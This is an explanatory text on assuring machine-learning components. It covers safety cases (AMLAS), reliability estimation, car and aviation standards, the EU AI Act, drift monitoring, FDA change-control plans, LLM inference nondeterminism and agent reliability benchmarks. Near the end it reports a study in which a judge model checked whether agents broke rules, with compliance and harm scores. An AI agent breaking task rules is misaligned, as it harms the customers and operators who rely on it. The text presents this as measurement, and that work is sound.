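An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, gives a method for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. The method has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument. The table follows one claim through the guidance's examples for a car that detects pedestrians.

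| Step | What the maker commits to |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement for the component | From 50 metres away, identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position |
| Performance of the network | Locate each within 5 pixels; detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Robustness of the network | Do so throughout a defined range of lighting, whatever the person's pose |
| Data | Images in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting, from a camera placed as on the car |
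| Labels | Mark each pedestrian at the point nearest the road |
| Evidence | Results on data that had no influence on training, then tests of the whole system |

Someone who doubts the top claim can work down the table and ask at each step why the lower commitment is enough to support the one above. The lower rows matter because flawed data can undermine every claim above them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men. In another study, a model for eye disease made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

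The step from the first row to the second is the hardest to defend. The guidance gives 0.93 as an illustration and does not derive it from a level of risk. A detector that just met it could miss 7 people in 100. The car takes many pictures as it approaches, and if the errors were independent, it would miss the same person in five successive pictures with probability

0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0000017

or about twice in a million. But the five pictures show the same person in the same coat and the same light, so a detector that misses her once will probably miss her again. The true figure could be anywhere between two in a million and 7 per cent, and the maker needs tests on whole approaches to find out.

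AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirement in the first row is correct, which the safety case for the whole car must prove. It mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the whole method to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They believed they were the first to apply all of it independently of its inventors. They deliberately gave SMIRK a minimal operational design domain, and still needed a large safety case with 34 separate pieces of evidence.

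Some of the difficulties Borg and colleagues report are about judgement more than engineering. The team needed a single score to choose between trained models, and any such score implies how many needless stops are worth one missed pedestrian. They concluded that the whole team must agree on that trade-off. They also found that simulated training images were least convincing as examples of things that are not pedestrians. This makes sense, since a simulator contains only the objects somebody has modelled and may lack things found on real streets, such as mannequins and inflatable snowmen.

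The project is good evidence that outsiders can apply the method from start to finish. It provides no evidence on whether systems with such a safety case have fewer accidents, and the case does not cover deliberate attacks.

Asking a company to argue that its own product is safe is also risky. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) addresses this with "defeaters", reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. British defence officials and outside experts took part in two workshops to look for them. A defeater for SMIRK might be that its simulator contains nobody in a wheelchair. Once someone has written that down, the team has to answer it or narrow its claim.

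### Estimating reliability cell by cell

A safety case for a system of this kind usually needs a failure rate somewhere. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way of calculating one for a classifier. (This is a different team from the one that studied neuron coverage.) They use the same sum as Musa's operational profile,

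p = Σ P(i) f(i)

but i now stands for a cell, a small region of the space of possible inputs, instead of a kind of input.

The engineers first divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. They choose the cell size by measuring the distance between the closest examples of different classes. They then use data collected in use to estimate P(i), the probability that the next input falls in cell i. Next they generate random inputs inside each cell and count the wrong answers, which gives f(i). Finally they multiply P(i) by f(i) for each cell, add up the products, and calculate how uncertain the total is.

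Take a pedestrian detector with only three cells, each tested on 10,000 random variations of an image.

| Cell | Errors in 10,000 | f(i) | P(i) in summer | P(i) in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking in daylight | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Adult walking at dusk | 20 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Person crouching at night | 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In summer the failure rate is

0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00077

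and in winter it is

0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00307

The detector hasn't changed, but it now fails four times as often. Crouching people account for about two thirds of the summer failures but only one input in a hundred. This is the rarest cell, and its probability is also the hardest to measure. If its true share in summer were between 0.5 and 2 per cent, with daylight making up the difference, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0013, and more testing inside the cells would not narrow that range.

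Dong and colleagues tried the method on a challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and the classifier must label it red or green. They added two artificial datasets of the same kind, one with sparse training data and one with dense.

| Dataset | Cells | Errors on the test set | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
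| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues take the low estimates as a sign that these classifiers are robust, but the difference between these estimates and the test error is worrying. If the test points follow the same distribution as the points in use, the test error also estimates the failure rate, and for the sparse data it is almost ten times the new estimate.

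One possible cause is that the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as correct in empty cells, those with no labelled example. For example, the two-unit network reads a digit as a 7 when its top stroke is longer than 2 mm. The usual digits have no strokes near 2.5 mm, so the cell there is empty. The network answers 7 throughout the cell, so the method accepts 7 as correct and f(i) is zero. When the German supplier's 1s arrive, the engineers can update P(i) from the unlabelled scans, perhaps to 20 per cent, but the estimated failure rate does not change. It rises by 20 points once somebody labels a single German 1. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about empty cells is strong, and that it fails where a classifier does worse than guessing.

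The stated uncertainty also looks too small. For the Siemens data, the paper reports a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899 per cent. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give a limit of about 0.88 per cent. The printed limit equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance itself. Either the variance column contains standard deviations or the limits are wrong.

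Nobody can test every cell when the inputs are photographs. An image from the simulated underwater vehicle in one of the case studies consists of 196,608 numbers, and even splitting each number's range in two would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a random sample of cells around images they have collected. No cell covers an unfamiliar kind of object, and the profile depends on another learned component.

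In the image experiments, training on adversarial examples lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater vehicle. But for a small ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs, the same training cut a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall.

The method also assumes that the collected data represent actual use, that inputs are evenly spread within each cell, and that the errors in the various estimates are independent. The paper acknowledges that independence is hard to justify. The method is most useful for identifying the assumptions behind a claimed failure rate. The rate itself deserves much less trust than its four decimal places suggest.

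### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the established standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions. But a camera system can work as designed and still be dangerous, for example if it fails to recognise a cyclist in low sun. ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

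ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Verification tests cover the known dangerous situations. Validation looks for unknown ones and adds them to the known ones, and the manufacturer repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not attacks. The manufacturer still has to decide what evidence to collect and argue that it is enough, which a method such as AMLAS can help with.

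ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full international standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It describes what a safety case should cover but does not set a failure rate that every product must meet.

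In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with the least demanding uses. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the agency's first usable guidance, which covered only Level 1 systems, those that assist a human. A second edition of the guidance in 2024 added systems that work in a team with people, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on proposed rules. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for developing aviation products that contain machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025.

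The rules for railways were stricter. According to Delseny and colleagues, the European railway software standard in force in 2021 did not recommend artificial intelligence for anything above its lowest safety level.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Most of these documents are voluntary, though an authority may accept them as evidence. The European Union's AI Act is law, and its Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and makers may use back-up and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Makers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Where relevant, they must also guard against adversarial examples and tampering with the training data.

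The article gives no numbers, so a maker can't tell from the text whether 93 per cent is appropriate. That detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission originally wanted these standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. By the end of that year the first standard, on quality management, had only reached public comment.

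The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to systems built into products that already need safety approval.

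Article 15 of the EU AI Act has limited direct effect on this section's examples. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own European safety laws, and the Act mostly leaves its requirements to be taken into account in future rules under those laws. An invoice reader is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Statistical evidence or a protective layer

Testing alone can't show that any software meets the limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and regulations don't allow a single failure to cause the loss of such a critical function. The error rates measured for learned components are also far above the limit. Even the classifier for points in a square was wrong on about one in 200 inputs, by the most favourable estimate.

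Delseny and colleagues compare the network's own error rate with the risk the system is allowed to carry. If the error rate is much lower, ordinary engineering mistakes matter more and the existing standards are enough. If the two are similar, engineers have to control both the network's errors and their own mistakes. If the error rate is much higher, programming the network more carefully will not help, and the system needs an independent safeguard to catch the network's errors.

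The argument for statistics is that many systems don't have to meet the target set for airliners. French railways have long accepted a new system if it is at least as safe as the one it replaces, and Dong and colleagues suggest a similar comparison with human performance. For emergency brakes, an annex to the preliminary version of ISO 21448 likewise sets the limit at the rate of rear-end collisions without the system. If drivers had one such collision every 500,000 km, then 1.5 million km of independent driving without a dangerous event, a distance a car company can cover, would show with 95 per cent confidence that the new system causes fewer.

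The rarer an accident is, the more testing it takes to estimate its rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was no deadlier than American drivers. A large fleet can cover that distance, but the result applies only to the software and roads tested. Dong and colleagues wanted to compare their underwater vehicle with human divers but found too few records of the divers' performance.

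Some statisticians try to demonstrate lower failure rates by combining test results with prior reasons for confidence, such as a very simple design. Dong and colleagues accept this approach for conventional software but consider such prior knowledge hard to obtain for learned components.

A protective layer changes what engineers have to show. In the Simplex design, a complicated controller normally runs the machine, while a simple monitor checks that it stays within safe limits and switches to a simple back-up controller if it doesn't. Suppose a learned controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours. To keep accidents to at most one per billion hours, the monitor and back-up may fail in at most one of every million such emergencies. Three million independent trials without a failure would support that claim, and a good simulator makes that many trials feasible. The monitor may also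 be simple enough for engineers to prove correct.

Using a monitor to check a learned component works only if the monitor can be simple. A few lines of code can check whether a drone is too close to the ground. To check whether a camera has missed a pedestrian, the monitor must detect pedestrians itself, so it is either another learned component or something crude, such as a radar that stops the car for any obstacle. That radar would also stop the car for a drifting carton, which the driver behind may not expect. A second camera system helps little in fog or glare, which can make both fail at once.

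The people who favour statistics also rely on other safeguards. In their hazard analysis for the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues call for a minimum classifier reliability, acoustic guidance, and keeping the greatest safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. For the strictest targets, the case for a protective layer seems much stronger than the case for relying on statistics, at the error rates measured so far.

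Pedestrian recognition is harder to assure because no simple monitor can do it. Makers therefore have to rely on measured failure rates, a narrow operational design domain and, in many cars, a driver who is still watching the road.

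## When staying robust requires changing the system

A safety case covers one version of a system, and AMLAS assumes that the learned component stopped learning before release. But many companies expect a learned component to get worse as its inputs change, and they plan to replace its weights every few months. The classical definitions imply that a robust program keeps working without modification, so either these systems aren't robust or "robust" now describes something larger than the program.

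### Four ways to run a learned component

The simplest choice is to keep the weights unchanged after release. The accounts office tests its network once, and the result holds as long as the invoices stay the same.

The engineers could instead retrain the network every quarter on the latest twelve months of invoices, and test each new version before releasing it. A new version can misread invoices that the old one read correctly. If the number of correct answers on 1,000 held-out invoices rises from 952 to 960, retraining may have fixed 20 errors and introduced 12 others, so the engineers need to compare the versions invoice by invoice. A twelve-month window can also leave out a supplier who sends one invoice every two years.

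A network that learns during use adjusts its own weights as clerks correct it, so nobody tests each version before it schedules payments. It can also learn from its own mistakes. Suppose it treats any payment that no clerk corrects as right. It misreads a German 1 as a 7, the clerks don't notice, and the wrong date becomes another training example. (Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that learn in use to reduce the risk of such feedback loops.)

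Finally, the office might rent a language model over the internet, and the supplier might replace it. This would happen without any action by the office's engineers, who may not know about it.

### What a drift monitor can detect

Drift is a change in the data over time. To monitor it, engineers choose a reference period, such as the three months after release. They record figures that the program can measure without the right answers, such as the share of handwritten invoices, how often the network reads each digit, and its average confidence. They then calculate the same figures for recent invoices, and the monitor raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would easily explain. After an alarm, a clerk works out the right answers for a sample of recent invoices to see whether accuracy has fallen.

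The usual server monitoring is no substitute for tracking a model's accuracy. Nirujan and colleagues point out that accuracy can fall while processor and memory use stay normal.

An alarm doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a switch from white to blue paper may set it off without affecting the network. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the network is working correctly. The two-unit network had a confidence of 1.0 on every German 1 it misread, so a monitor that tracked only confidence would have missed the problem.

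Some changes don't show in the inputs. Suppose a supplier emails the office in June to say that it now wants payment in 14 days instead of 30. If its invoices look the same as they did in May, every figure the monitor records stays the same, but the right payment date for each invoice is now 16 days earlier. Researchers call this change in the relation between an input and its right answer concept drift. Detecting it requires labels, which are the right answers for given inputs.

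Labels usually arrive late, because the supplier has no reason to complain until the fourteenth day has passed and may wait weeks longer. Some labels never arrive, since few suppliers complain about being paid early. An office that counts complaints will therefore underestimate its errors, and a network retrained on those complaints will learn mainly about late payments. Having a clerk check a random sample every week avoids this bias but takes up the clerk's time.

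### False alarms and delay

Someone has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Suppose 10 per cent of the office's 100 daily invoices are normally handwritten, and the share then rises to 15 per cent. The table compares three alarm rules, assuming that invoices arrive independently and the change starts on a Monday.

| Alarm if handwritten invoices reach | False alarms | Average time to detect the change |
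|---|---|---|
| 16 in a day | One every 5 weeks | 2.3 working days |
| 20 in a day | One every 2 years | 9.4 working days |
| 70 in a five-day week | One every 7 years | 6.6 working days |

The weekly rule does better than the second daily rule on both measures because it uses 500 invoices at a time, but it is slower to detect a large change. If half the invoices became handwritten on a Monday, either daily rule would almost certainly raise the alarm that evening, while the weekly rule could not raise it until Friday.

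The best rule depends on how much harm a delay does. With the earlier accuracies of 98 per cent on typed invoices and 70 per cent on handwritten ones, this change lowers overall accuracy from 95.2 to 93.8 per cent, which adds 1.4 errors a day. The first rule lets about 3 extra errors through before the alarm, and the second about 13. If such a change happens once a year and each false alarm takes half a day to investigate, an office that chose the first rule would spend about five extra days a year to prevent ten errors. An accounts office might reasonably decide against that, but a hospital monitoring a diagnostic program might accept the extra work.

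Detecting the same fall from labels alone would take longer. A clerk would have to check about 1,600 invoices, or sixteen days' post, to have a four-in-five chance of noticing it with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

### Self-adaptive software

Engineers designed programs that respond to change by themselves long before retraining became common. In 2003 Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM described a loop in which a manager program monitors a system, analyses whether it still meets its goals, plans a change and executes it. Engineers call the loop MAPE-K, after these four steps and the knowledge about the system that they share. Rainbow, a framework from Carnegie Mellon University, used such a loop to choose among strategies that people had written in advance. If a news site was responding too slowly, for instance, Rainbow might add a server or have the site send text without pictures.

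People can only write strategies in advance for situations they foresee. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write new strategies when needed. They used a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a mathematical model of the system, to decide whether each strategy was safe to use.

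In the main test, a simulated robot must reach three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to either side with probability 0.15 each. Among other requirements, the robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8. Its controller, the part that chooses its moves, is an ordered list of rules. One rule might allow any move that brings the robot closer to its goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path.

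Before each run, the manager program checks the current rules against a model of the new map. If they fail, it searches its library for a list of rules that passes. If none does, a language model writes a new list, and the checker reports where it fails and which rule is responsible. In one case, a rule allowed a move with a 15 per cent risk of slipping into the obstacle. The language model added a condition that ruled out such moves everywhere. The manager uses a new list only if it passes the final check, and otherwise postpones the run.

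Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 on small grids passed on about 90 per cent of unseen maps, most of them larger. The best alternative, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, passed on 77 per cent of the random maps and 60 per cent of the patterned ones. Much of the rules' success came from checking them, since the language model's first attempt passed on only 76 per cent of the random maps and 43 per cent of the patterned ones. In three hand-picked sequences of 12 maps, each run with three different starting libraries, the manager found or wrote a verified list of rules in 104 of 108 runs. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds to generate one.

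The method did less well on Pac-Man, where no list passed on games longer than length 20 and all 13 attempts to write a new one failed. The manager therefore did not run these games, which is better than deploying a bad controller but leaves the task undone. The guarantees also hold only if the model of the map is exact. Arya and colleagues wrote the vocabulary for the rules by hand, including the term for a risky move, so a danger the vocabulary couldn't express might have been much harder to avoid.

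This kind of adaptation is still much easier to check than retraining a network. Only a list of a few dozen rules changes, and the checker can calculate their effect on the whole grid before the robot moves. The accounts office has no exact model of handwriting, so it has to check a retrained network on samples.

### Planned change in medical devices

Medical device makers in the United States generally need new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every quarter might have to apply every quarter. In December 2022 Congress changed the law so that the FDA can approve certain future changes when it approves the device.

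The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays might plan to retrain it each quarter and release a new version only if that version found at least 95 per cent of cases in a fixed test and raised no more false alarms than the old one. The company could then release these versions without a new application, but it would probably need one to make the program look for tumours as well.

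The plan can't cover every change the maker might later want to make. According to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications. The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance allowed both updates that people approve and updates that software makes automatically. Under that edition, failing to follow the plan, for example by releasing a version that missed its performance target, was a deviation that could lead to seizure of the device or a court order.

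Under the 2024 edition, an approved plan is one of the device's "technological characteristics". In effect, the agency approves a program together with a way of changing it. But when a maker seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles an older one with a plan, it must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small updates from becoming the standard for the next product.

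The plan permits updates but doesn't require them. A company that decides not to retrain is still following the plan, even if hospitals have bought new X-ray machines and the program now misses more cases. Other rules on device quality still apply, but the plan doesn't ensure that the company will respond to drift.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the maker had "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that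 might affect compliance. Changes that a system makes by continuing to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer's program for ranking job applicants. (Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the companies that gave support or input to the series of papers.) If the retailer starts using the program to decide promotions, and adds staff attendance records and analysis of video interviews, the change is probably substantial. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is a less clear case, since it may slightly alter how well the program performs for different groups of people. Lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist, without changing any code or data, is also a less clear case.

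Whether a change counts as a substantial modification often depends on what the maker wrote in the first assessment, so the maker has a reason to describe future changes broadly. The FDA prefers a few specific changes, which leaves less room for broad descriptions. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

Assessing each system separately can miss the effect of a change on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert nurses afterwards. The maker of the first program retrains it on more recent patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The second program now receives risk scores that mean something slightly different. Its alerts may get worse even though it has not been changed and the first program's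 retraining was not a substantial modification.

The definition also doesn't apply when the world changes but the system doesn't. The Act covers that case through monitoring after release, in which makers gather experience from the system's use to find out whether they need to correct anything.

### Models that a supplier changes

In a fourth variant of the retailer's case, the vendor replaces the program's underlying language model with a newer one, which significantly changes the program's accuracy. The retailer may have no say in the replacement. According to Schnurr, whether this change is substantial depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such a replacement.

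The best-known evidence on such changes, now mainly of historical interest, is a 2023 comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-4 by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. In the first version of the study, its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 to 2 per cent. Many readers concluded that the model had become less capable.

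Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured changes in behaviour instead. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the answer with the marks included. In the first prime-number test, all the numbers were prime. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and the fall in accuracy was smaller, from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June.

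A change in the format of the model's output can still break a program that depends on it, even though the critics were right about capability. If the office's payment software expects a bare date and the new model returns the same date inside a polite sentence, the software may reject every answer. The fault is easy to fix once somebody notices it.

Customers can often avoid silent changes by requesting a dated version of a model, but only until the supplier withdraws that version. OpenAI added GPT-4.5 to its API, the interface that other companies' programs use, in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April and switched it off there in July. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, though not at that time from the API. A customer whose model is withdrawn has to move to another one and repeat its tests, even if the old system was meeting every requirement.

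Arya and colleagues list changed or retired models as a threat to anyone repeating their experiment. But their design makes the robot less vulnerable to such changes, because the language model only writes the rules, and a verified list of rules keeps working after the model is retired. An office that calls a rented model for every invoice does not have this protection.

In these cases, it is also unclear whether the system or its environment has changed. If the rented model counts as part of the office's system, the supplier modified that system by replacing the model. If the model counts as outside software, replacing it is an environmental deviation, which a robust payment program should tolerate.

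### What each view has to measure

On the strict view, an update is maintenance, so a system that needs one to keep meeting its requirements is not robust to the change that made it necessary. To measure robustness in this sense, the office would keep a frozen copy of its network, test it on a fresh sample of labelled invoices each month, and report how long its accuracy stays above, say, 95 per cent. If one network lasts three months and another eighteen, the second is more robust to the changes that occurred, a difference that frequent retraining could hide.

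The wider view is that the robust unit consists of the model, the monitoring, the update process and the people who run them. It resembles the "value robustness" of Ross and colleagues, who wanted designers to combine resistance to change with the ability to alter a system. Its supporters have to measure the whole process. For the office, the cost of a change is roughly

extra errors = invoices per day × rise in error rate × (days to detect + days to repair)

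With the rule of 20 handwritten invoices in a day, and ten days to label new examples, retrain and test, the move to 15 per cent handwritten costs

100 × 0.014 × (9.4 + 10) ≈ 27 errors

If nobody updated the network, the same change would cause about 350 extra errors in a 250-day working year. The office would also have to report its false alarms, the updates it withdrew, and the new errors each update introduced. To test the process, it could feed German invoices to a copy of the system without telling the staff, much as Netflix injects faults, and time the response.

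Evidence of this kind is scarce. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect monitoring, records and human responsibility in a closed loop. Arya and colleagues measured a complete loop, but in simulated worlds for which the manager already had exact models.

The frozen measurement is still necessary, even though the wider view reasonably describes how companies keep learned components useful. How quickly a component gets worse determines how fast the rest of the process has to be. A ten-day repair time is fine for a network that loses one percentage point a year. But if a German supplier's first invoices arrive on Monday and are due on Wednesday, the payments depend entirely on the network as it stands.

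## Language models and agents as software components

A rented language model can give the accounts office different answers to the same question even when the provider hasn't released a new version and the office hasn't changed the settings. For example, a clerk might ask on Monday when the Ohio supplier's invoice is due and get the answer 3 April, then ask in the same words on Tuesday and get 3 May. Anyone measuring how the model copes with a changed environment first has to know how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

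### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token and picks one at random, favouring high scores, which is called sampling. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token. As Ortin noted, even this does not guarantee identical output, because of how computers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. With three significant digits,

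(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first line each 4 disappears in the rounding. In the second, the two 4s make 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the calculations language models do when answering don't require the processor to add results in whatever order they finish. It therefore rejects the popular explanation that a model's output varies for the same input because thousands of calculations run at once and their results are added in a varying order. A graphics processor that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

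The number of requests that the server handles together does change. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers. If a request is alone, the server splits its row between two processing units to keep both busy, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each unit takes whole rows and adds from left to right, calculating ((a + b) + c) + d. The rounding can therefore differ even though the request is the same.

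The clerk's answer therefore depends partly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always gives the same results, but the clerk can't control the other requests, so for her they are part of the operating environment. In some models, each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

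These differences usually affect only the last few digits of a token's score. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, the differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its answer builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy varied between the combinations, though much less when the computer kept more digits. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which the best and worst observed scores from supposedly deterministic runs differed by up to 70 per cent.

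### What deterministic inference guarantees

To prevent nondeterminism in inference (running a trained model), Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the server's arithmetic routines so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum about *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the modified server produced only one distinct answer, and a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

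The slowdown can be much larger. When Zhao and colleagues timed one step of generation for 32 requests, the fixed-order routines increased the time from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. *LLM-42* (2026) says that the slowdown affects every request, including those from customers who don't need repeatable answers, and suggests that this may be why deterministic inference is still largely confined to debugging and verification.

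Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. Most of the fast routines give a request the same result regardless of its position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch with dummy requests up to a fixed size. With this method, the same step took 32.6 milliseconds.

They write their guarantee as

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

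where Y is the output, x the prompt and s the random seed. C stands for the other requests, p for the position in the batch and a for the order of arrival. Everything after the semicolon may change without affecting the output. The guarantee assumes the same weights, settings, hardware and software. It also has to cover the whole server, because, as *Vosti* (2026) argues, perfect arithmetic can't help if the scheduler or the cache supplies it with a different input.

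This is robustness in the classical sense, but only to the behaviour of other customers. The prompt x is the same on both sides of the equation, so the guarantee does not cover a reworded prompt. A deterministic server might answer 3 April every time a clerk types "When do we pay the Ohio invoice dated 03/04/2026?" and 3 May every time she types "ohio inv 03/04/2026, due when?". Engineers could reproduce the error, which makes it easier to investigate, but a clerk who uses the second wording still pays late. A model that phrases its reply differently on every run but always gives 3 April would serve the office better.

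### Fifteen models under changed conditions

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing a series of actions and calling tools, such as a search engine or a database. Variation does more harm in an agent because each action changes what the model sees next. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents repairing software often take more than 40 steps. If each of 40 steps had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, and no later step repaired a mistake, about 67 per cent of runs would succeed.

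Developers seldom test the resilience of agents. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 per cent of the tests concerned qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those were about security.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a customer and changes bookings, and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

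Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The team then repeated the tasks with failing tools, with altered interfaces and with reworded instructions. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked whether the agent had broken any rules. The table gives the twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

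| Measure | How the score is calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed | Low for all models |
| Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs | Clearly higher than for order |
| Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's | Runs often differ |
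| Use of resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on | Large swings, mostly on GAIA |
| Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | Near the maximum for most models |
| Altered interfaces | The same, with altered interfaces | Near the maximum for most models |
| Reworded instructions | The same, with paraphrases | Varies widely between models |
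| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate | Better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | Better on τ-bench, not on GAIA |
| Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² | Better on τ-bench |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Best in the newest models |
| Harm | 1 − average weight of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation | Mostly low to moderate harm |

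Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, but report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Outcome consistency captures something that average success does not. Take two agents that each succeed in 60 per cent of runs over 100 tasks.

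| Agent | At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60 tasks | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
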